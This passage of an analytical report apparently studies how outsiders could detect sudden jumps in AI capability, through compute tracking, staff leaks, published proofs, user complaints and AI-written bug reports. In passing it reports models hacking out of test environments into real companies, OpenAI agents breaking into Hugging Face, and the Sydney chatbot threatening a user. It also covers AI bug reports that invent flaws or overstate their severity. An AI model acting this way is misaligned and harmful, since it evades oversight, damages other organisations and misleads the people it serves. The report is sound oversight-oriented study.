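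President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 set a higher threshold in the United States. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) cites this as an example of governments changing their own thresholds. Congress had not passed a replacement by early December 2026. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers, but does not require developers to declare a training run in advance.

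### DeepSeek, November 2024 to January 2025

On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, it shook the stock market. The case is a good test of whether compute data could have given a warning, because DeepSeek published so much along the way.

| Date | Event | Days before the market reaction |
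|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek opens R1-Lite-Preview to the public and reports scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics | 68 |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report | 32 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, which anyone can download | 7 |
| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value, and Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | 0 |

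Most of what alarmed investors had been public for weeks. Anyone could try the preview in November. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked on the tiny budget the day V3 came out, so at least one prominent specialist had recognised the achievement a month before markets and politicians reacted.

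Compute data gave no such warning about DeepSeek-V3. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of those two numbers, or 3.3·10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The chips would have drawn roughly three megawatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images.

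Chip counts could even have been misleading. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was known to have about 10,000 older Nvidia chips, enough to show that DeepSeek was a serious developer. But xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 newer chips, so anyone ranking developers by hardware would have put DeepSeek far behind the American leaders.

The step from V3 to R1 took still less computing power. DeepSeek later reported that it used about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had needed. Even a perfect record of DeepSeek's electricity use would have shown little when the model gained its reasoning ability.

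DeepSeek's R1 was a jump relative to what most people expected of the company, but it did not move the frontier, because OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. R1 is therefore an example of an advance by a developer that few were watching. The market's reaction was partly a false alarm. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

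### What is known about Chinese developers in 2026

DeepSeek's computing resources are still hard to see from outside. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail. Leaks are a separate channel from monitoring computing power and data centres.

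Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so a count of the chips inside China misses some of their compute. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times reported that the developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If that is right, overseas compute matters a great deal. Licence applications could become a new source of information about who is using it.

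Another shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an "industrial scale". In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

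Distillation makes training compute a poor guide to capability because the student model benefits from the compute used to train a stronger model, its teacher. The Commission's guidelines do not count that compute. They do count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but this is usually a much smaller amount. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as capable as its teacher and remain below the threshold.

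### Jumps without new hardware

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability even when nobody copies anything. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Something that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in seven months at the fastest. The range is so wide that nobody can confidently predict what a fixed compute threshold will catch a year from now.

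Reinforcement learning has had a similar effect, as R1 showed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration of April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Hardware growth was slowing around then. Quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, more than twice the rate since. The 2023 surge may have been an early warning, if its chips made the later models possible, but a single episode can't settle that, and nobody in 2023 could have predicted reasoning models from sales figures alone.

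Developers can also use more computation when they run a model, by letting it work longer or by running many copies at once. Training thresholds don't cover this computation. For example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could thus support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Tracking only operations per second would have missed this gain, which affects how much damage a dangerous model could do once it exists.

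Eliciting a latent capability requires no new hardware, and neither does a model's escape from a test, so satellite images would not reveal either event. Compute is therefore mainly useful as a warning sign for the first of the four types of jump, a new model trained inside a company, and only if the company trains it with much more compute than before.

### The case for watching compute

Supporters of compute monitoring accept many of these limits. They mainly argue that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies being watched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. More than one group can also monitor the sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis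 sells a private model that also relies on satellite images.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, go further and call compute the main point at which governments could intervene. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or continuously monitoring data centres. Chips that report their own location are further off, since there are no working prototypes yet. Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to halt AI development, which goes beyond using compute data for early warning. Limiting a developer's chips can slow it down even if nobody knows what its models can do.

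Of the six channels, only compute lets outsiders see something, without help from anyone inside the company, before a model leaves it. Users, hacked organisations and testers of downloadable models don't need the developer's cooperation either, but they usually have to wait until the model is in use outside the company. Employees can leak information earlier, at some risk to themselves.

Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware and from large investments by well-informed people. That makes them useful for forecasting progress over several years, but DeepSeek shows how little can be inferred from them about a particular developer in a particular month.

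Compute data could be more useful if other channels used it. Regulators could compare it with the notices they receive, and question a company that had run a very large cluster for months without declaring a model. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model that it discovers without having been notified.

Evaluators could use the same data to decide when to ask for access. Colossus 2's first cluster was running by about October 19, 2025, so a model trained on it for 90 days could have existed by mid-January 2026. An evaluator could then have asked the site's users what they had trained there, without waiting for a launch announcement.

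## Researchers' public statements, leaks and published results

Satellite images can show that a company has the machines to train a much stronger model, but its staff know whether it has trained one. Outsiders learn what the staff know through social media posts, leaks to reporters, resignation letters, joint statements and published research. Some of these are much better evidence of a capability jump than others. A company's published mathematical proof that a computer can check is good evidence of one ability, whatever the company's motives. A researcher's warning that superhuman AI is close may be sincere and well informed without providing evidence about any existing model.

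The earlier calculation for alarms also applies to public statements and published results. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff at leading companies issue a grave public warning in 30 percent of months without a jump and 40 percent of months with one. A new warning then multiplies the odds of a jump by only about 1.3. If a company publishes a solution to a famous open problem in 1 percent of months without a jump and 20 percent of months with one, the solution multiplies the odds by 20.

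### OpenAI's board and the launch of ChatGPT

Company directors may also have to rely on public sources. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said in an interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). If so, the board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, heard of the launch no sooner than the public did.

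Toner was not a neutral witness, since she had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Managers may simply not have thought ChatGPT important enough to mention, because it put a chat window on a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers. That would be just as bad for early warning, since a rule requiring managers to report important developments to the board fails if they don't see that a development is important.

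### Q*, November 2023

Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said several researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. The researchers reportedly thought it could threaten humanity. The project was called Q*, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, it could solve simple mathematical problems on its own.

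The evidence for the letter was thin. Reuters had not seen it, and the people who wrote it did not respond to questions. One source said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees about both Q* and the letter. OpenAI replied that Murati had only told employees what the media were about to report. The Decoder also reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

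OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, almost ten months after the leak. Press reports that year, again citing unnamed sources, said that Q* had become a project code-named Strawberry, which was also o1's nickname. This makes it likely that Q* was real and an early step towards reasoning models, but it does not confirm that the board received a letter or that the November 2023 system already worked the way o1 does.

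If the link is right, the leak gave unusually early notice of the shift to reasoning models, two years before Ho and colleagues published their evidence that progress had sped up. But it was a false alarm about imminent danger, and a minister who read the story in 2023 would have learned only that some researchers were alarmed by a system that could do simple mathematics.

### Results from models nobody outside could use

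When a company publishes an unreleased model's work, outsiders have firmer evidence to examine. On July 19, 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model had worked within the contestants' time limits and without tools. OpenAI published the solutions, which former medallists had graded for the company, and said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the Olympiad's own graders had marked its solutions. The second result made it much less likely that the first was a fluke or an exaggeration.

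Three months later, OpenAI staff raised a false alarm. Kevin Weil, a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions already in the published literature. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, and that Weil deleted the post after criticism from mathematicians and from Google DeepMind's chief executive. The mistake was discovered quickly because the claim was about specific problems that specialists could look up.

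Staff can also be wrong about a proof they have in front of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five attempts were probably correct but rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Since then, companies have increasingly published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Humans still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one the mathematicians meant to prove.

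By August 1, 2026, OpenAI had announced a stronger set of results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Anyone following mathematics therefore had about five weeks' notice of a strong new model before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

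Outside observers couldn't tell how large the advance was because, as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. Ten successes in ten attempts would be evidence of a far more capable model than ten in a thousand.

### The Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Almost nobody outside the company had heard of the model that found the proof.

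The dates below come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since training began |
|---|---|---|
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | 0 |
| September 1 | Staff hear a rumour and set the model to work on the open Millennium problems | 4 |
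| September 5 | The model's agents find the proof, 88 hours after the first of them started | 8 |
| September 6 | OpenAI tells Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University | 9 |
| September 7 | Buckmaster makes the news public, two minutes before midnight | 10 |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes the proof | 11 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 42 days after putting it into internal use, a count that excludes training time. OpenAI also recognised the jump quickly. It cites the new model's "step change in performance" as one reason it started the project on September 1, four days into training.

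Before Buckmaster's statement, however, outsiders had little information about the new model. OpenAI had told the public about GPT‑6 Astra, which it had only just released, but it describes the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents but does not mention informing a regulator or an independent evaluator. This is weak evidence that it told neither, since a mathematics announcement might not cover the subject. The public heard early because of a dispute over scientific credit and because OpenAI wanted to show how fast its models were improving. Neither reason would necessarily apply to a model that had become much better at something dangerous.

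The rumour that started the project was partly wrong. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had heard that two Millennium problems were solved, and that Altman said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had used several companies' models to solve a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had only an unverified proof of an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

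But the rumour was right that AI could now make progress on problems this hard, and OpenAI acted on it the same day. It spent several million dollars to find out whether its own model could do as well. Rumours like this spread among researchers, so a competitor may be able to respond before any regulator hears them, and it may do so by pushing its own models further.

### What a proof leaves unclear

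Mathematicians could check the proof themselves because OpenAI published it in Lean, but they had to take the company's word for which model had found it and how much help the model had received.

Staff helped the agents considerably. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

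The result therefore shows what the model could do with a lot of money and expert guidance. It is more relevant to the danger from a government or large company that controls such a model than to the danger from a single criminal who uses one.

The dispute over credit also affects how big the jump appears. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex in their work, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had benefited from that work. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, and that the two sides' proofs differed significantly. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If the key idea had come from users, outsiders would have overestimated the model's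 ability to find such an idea on its own.

### The October manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits "an internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the model was probably the one in that announcement or a later version of it.

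None of the manuscripts was as famous as the Navier–Stokes proof, but together they were better evidence of a broad jump. This time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore produced results on roughly 9 percent of them. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. A model that gets hundreds of results with that little computing power for each does not need 10,000 agents to be useful, and if it became public, far more people could use it this way.

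The 9 percent figure is still hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the problems were and how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Bello notes that OpenAI released roughly half the results unconfirmed, on its collaborators' advice. Bello argues that advanced models now produce more than people can promptly check, even in mathematics. When that happens, the first signal of a new ability could be public for weeks before anyone recognises it.

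The manuscripts also contain a clue about how long results stay inside the company. One of the three withdrawn files has September 18 in its name, 18 days before the manuscripts' release on October 6. The new model was still unavailable to the public that day, 39 days after training began, and OpenAI said it was working on releasing it responsibly.

Mathematical results are among the easiest for a company to publish, since they are impressive and mostly harmless. A company that found a similar leap in a model's ability to design biological weapons would have good reasons to keep the details secret. Published results are therefore a biased sample of what unreleased models can do.

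A sudden leap in a model's mathematical ability may come with one in hacking. Mythos Preview made its large gains in both fields together, and both are easier to train because a model can check whether it has succeeded. One model is not enough to establish a pattern, but a sudden leap in mathematics is a good reason to ask the developer for its latest hacking results.

### Warnings about risk

Many statements by staff discuss where AI is heading but don't claim that a particular model has made a jump. The largest was the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces its text. The letter warned that leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an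 international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later and more than 1,300 by September. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. By one early count, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The count took employee numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

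The letter identified no model and no new ability, although its timing looks impressive in hindsight because OpenAI began training its new model exactly a month later. Its signers had an obvious reason to speak up that summer, since the public had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expected rapid progress, but asking the same employees the same questions every month would be a better way to detect a sudden change in what they were seeing.

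Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew even more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan dates the resignation post to September 7, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates it to September 8. Either way, it coincided with the Navier–Stokes news, and a reader could easily have assumed that Coxon had seen something similar at Anthropic.

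Coxon's published words do not support that. The most alarming line in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) is a forecast that these "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". None of the press reports quotes Coxon describing a test result or an unreleased model.

There is better evidence that Coxon was sincere. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resignation came two months before any equity would have vested, so Coxon gave up a financial stake and had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. People who give up money to say something probably believe it, but they can still be mistaken.

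Two Anthropic colleagues publicly backed part of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. But as Nolan points out, machine learning researchers in a 2022 AI Impacts survey typically gave a 10 percent chance of a similar disaster when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Because such estimates were already common before ChatGPT existed, Hubinger's isn't evidence that something changed in September 2026. The other colleague, Samuel Marks, mentioned concrete events that were already public, in which models had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

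The same article contains one piece of evidence about a particular jump, which came from OpenAI. At its press briefing on the Navier–Stokes proof, the company told reporters that since August 28 it had been training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

People could easily read too much into such timing, as an earlier resignation shows. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reported on February 13 that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic. Eleven days later, the company put Mythos Preview into internal use. Sharma may have known about the model, but the resignation was a general warning about the world and about Sharma's own values. Several companies train new models all year, so almost any resignation will fall shortly before or after an important new model.

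### How far to trust a hint

The people who know most about an unreleased model are usually the least free to describe it. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An employee without legal protection may therefore say only that something worrying is happening, and omit the details others would need to check the claim. Outsiders also can't take silence as reassurance, as the weeks before the Mythos Preview leak showed.

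Financial motives distort what companies say. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of a breakthrough could raise their value. Even a warning can work as advertising, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is capable. These motives are a reason to discount vague claims, but they matter much less for a proof that anyone can verify with proof-checking software.

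People also remember cryptic posts that came before a major release as prophetic and forget most of those that led nowhere. The cases here can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they are the ones that attracted press coverage. A fair count would have to record every hint on the day it appeared, along with what it predicted and by when, and many hints are too vague to score.

The errors in these cases suggest that hints are easiest to check when they are specific and anyone can examine them. Specialists exposed the Erdős claim soon after Weil made it, and OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day. The Q* letter was a private document that even the reporters had not seen, so outsiders could not settle whether it existed.

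An official who hears such a rumour can, without deciding whether to believe it, ask the company whether it has a model much stronger than its last release, when training began, and what its tests of dangerous abilities have found. If a regulator had asked OpenAI these questions on September 1, a truthful answer would have revealed the new model a week before the public announcement.

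## Reports from users and from people who receive AI output

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can try it, including on tasks that no tester considered. Other people receive its work without asking for it, such as programmers who are sent bug reports that strangers wrote with AI. Users have found new abilities within days of a release, and in early 2026 programmers noticed that AI-written security reports had become useful. But this channel works best for abilities that people are happy to show others.

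### Abilities that outsiders made public

In four well-known cases, outsiders drew attention to an ability that the developer had not advertised. Current models far exceed all of them.

| Ability | Model available | Made public by | What OpenAI already knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writes working code | June 2020 | Sharif Shameem, July 2020 | Its early tests had produced simple programs | Codex, a version trained on code, in 2021 |
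| A five-word prompt improves reasoning | Early 2022 | Kojima and colleagues, May 2022 | No public sign that it knew | None at the time; o1 reasoned at length by default from 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays competent chess | September 2023 | Grant Slatton, within days | It had chosen strong chess games to train GPT-4 | A mention of those games in a December 2023 paper |
| o3 works out where a photograph was taken | April 16, 2025 | Users on X, within a day | It had tested an earlier model for this in 2023 | A statement about safeguards and monitoring |

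Shameem, a software developer, built a tool in which the user described a web page in English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, confirms that the company had seen GPT-3 write simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. On the paper's own set of 164 programming problems, GPT-3 scored zero. A company that relied on that test would have missed the coding ability that users were already demonstrating with working web pages.

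Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported the reasoning result in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after a question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer. With an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on the harder GSM8K. The wording affected the result, since the model scored only 15.5 percent on MultiArith when "Abrakadabra!" replaced the instruction. Anyone could type this prompt, without the worked examples that earlier chain-of-thought prompts had needed.

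In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, posted on a gaming forum that its characters did arithmetic better when told to explain each step. This first signal came almost two years before researchers measured the effect.

The chess case also depended on the prompt. OpenAI's chat models of the time played badly and often made illegal moves, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued whatever text it received. When that text was a chess game in standard notation, it usually supplied a sensible next move. Testers put its rating at roughly 1,750 to 1,800 Elo, about the level of a strong club player. OpenAI researchers later disclosed that the chess games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1,800 or higher. This doesn't cover the model that Slatton tried, but it suggests that someone at OpenAI had thought about chess.

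o3's ability to work out where a photo was taken surprised the public more than it surprised OpenAI. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V had described tests of whether that model could name the city in a picture, and warned that the ability could help someone locate a person. When TechCrunch compared o3 with the older GPT-4o in April 2025, GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer. The change was that o3 could zoom and crop the picture as it reasoned, and users enjoyed watching it.

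In three of the four cases, OpenAI already knew something about the ability, so outsiders only helped the public find out sooner. The step-by-step prompt is the clearest example of outsiders finding a latent capability first. An ordinary person could also easily check all four abilities by seeing whether the page loaded, the sum was right, the move was legal or the street was the right one, but a user can't check a virus protocol that way.

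### Three months of complaints about Bing

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. The chatbot had turned hostile after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman (*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, 2023) could not confirm that the transcript was authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

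Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that a customer service representative on that forum replied, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus found a further complaint dated December 5.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post. Within about ten days, users and journalists had published many similar conversations, including one in which the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. On February 19 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

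Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's post on February 20. Willison (2023) linked to it the same day, 89 days after Gupta wrote it. The post had been public all that time and, like the log entry in the earlier invented case, became easy to understand once people knew what Bing did. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, so dating the first signal now requires an archived copy.

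Gupta recognised the misbehaviour immediately. The reporting failed because the person responsible for passing on complaints did not know the product existed, and nobody who knew about it was reading the forum.

Microsoft also collected feedback more systematically, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the chat. OnMSFT reported that 71 percent of those ratings were positive in the week the problems became news. An average like that can't reveal a rare and severe failure. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then capped the length of conversations, at one point to six turns.

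Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but they had appeared in the company's field test in India.

The complaints may also have been the first public sign of a capability jump. Microsoft initially said the chat feature in India used earlier models. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing there. The test reportedly bypassed a joint safety board whose reviews, according to Microsoft, include assessing what a model can do. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about it informally after a board meeting.

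If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, the post came 111 days before OpenAI announced the model, which was the most capable released up to that point. Gupta had no way to know this and complained about rudeness. Users describe what bothers them, so a reader looking for signs of a stronger model would have had to infer its capability from how the insults were written.

### When AI bug reports became useful

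Open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, depend on strangers to report security flaws. Their maintainers must check every report, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so they regularly judge AI's work without having chosen to test any model.

For most of 2025, AI-generated bug reports were often worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, described one example in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site. It was a convincing report from May 2025 about a function that did not exist in curl, with a faked debugging session. About one report in six had once been real, but by the time curl stopped paying rewards for reports, fewer than one in twenty was useful, according to Stenberg in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system,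 said in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) that the kernel received about one hallucinated report a week.

Skilled users were already getting real results from public models. On May 22, 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described using o3, which OpenAI had released 36 days earlier, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. He had first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, which it found in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That rate is poor for a single attempt, but it is useful to someone who can run the model 100 times and discard the false alarms.

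Curl's maintainers had the same experience. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that tools from Aisle and ZeroPath, along with OpenAI's Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. So for months the project received both nonsense and excellent work from AI, depending largely on who was using it and with what tools.

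Stenberg's weekly emails, *Daniel's week*, show how the change in strangers' reports became apparent. Curl ended its rewards on February 1, 2026, and moved its reporting to another site for most of that month. It received eight reports there and confirmed one, according to the February 27 email. In the March 13 email, Stenberg wrote only that slop, the maintainers' word for worthless AI output, "may have dropped", and he thought the AI analysers had found most of what they could in the existing code. The March 20 email described a new AI scan at maximum settings that had returned almost a hundred issues, perhaps 80 to 90 percent of them accurate, so he had underestimated what the tools could still find, even though he was an expert who worked with them every week.

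Curl received more than ten security reports in the week ending March 27, 2026. On April 3, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the slop had given way to "a plain security report tsunami" and that many of the reports were "really good".

The kernel's maintainers had noticed the change earlier. In a comment that Willison reproduced, Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said that the security list had received two or three reports a week about two years before and about ten a week over the past year, with slop accounting for the increase. He said that since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. The team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Tarreau's comment was public by March 31, the date of a reply by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*.

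Both accounts therefore preceded Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, Tarreau's by at least a week and Stenberg's by at least four days. The rise in kernel reports had begun about three months before the announcement. Mythos Preview can't have caused it, because Anthropic's staff began using the model widely only in late February. The maintainers were seeing what people could do with other models and better tools. This supports the earlier argument, based on Aisle's results, that part of the danger attributed to Mythos Preview was already latent in models in public use.

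#### How good the evidence was

Ending the rewards could by itself have improved the average report, since people who sent nonsense in the hope of money had less reason to report. But the kernel saw a similar change, and a reply to gregkh, Kroah-Hartman's social media account, had attributed the kernel's relatively low volume of slop in 2025 to the lack of such incentives. More than twenty other projects confirmed the trend in an informal poll by Stenberg, described in the email of April 11, 2026. People who had seen no change were less likely to answer, so the poll can't show how widespread the trend was. Maintainers of the widely used programs glibc, Vim and Node.js also backed Stenberg's account in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

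By early April 2026, Stenberg already knew from reading curl's reports that something had changed, but the count of confirmed flaws showed little sign of it. The email of April 4 mentioned ten new reports in a week and two confirmed flaws waiting for publication, and a third was added a week later. Curl had received more than 30 reports in the four weeks to April 11. Only about one in ten had led to a confirmed flaw, below the old rate of one in six, although some were still open. Many of the others described real bugs with no effect on security, or unclear documentation.

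The numbers did not show the change until May, when curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, with about half the release cycle left.

A report's usefulness also depends on its claims. Stenberg (2026) reports that curl accepted 11 percent of a later batch of 45 AI findings as vulnerabilities and classed 80 percent as ordinary bugs. For reports earlier in the year, an average of about 43 percent were classed as ordinary bugs. The AI findings usually identified real faults in the code but overstated how serious they were.

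Mythos Preview did not stand out when it was used on curl. Someone with access to the model scanned 178,000 lines of code, and Stenberg received the results on May 6. They listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model had been "primarily marketing".

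That claim goes further than one scan can support. Curl is unusually well tested, and earlier AI tools had already removed the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledges. The scan also looked for flaws, but Mythos Preview's largest measured gain was in turning flaws into working attacks. The result shows that a maintainer can miss a jump in one skill while correctly reporting progress in another.

#### What duplicate reports reveal

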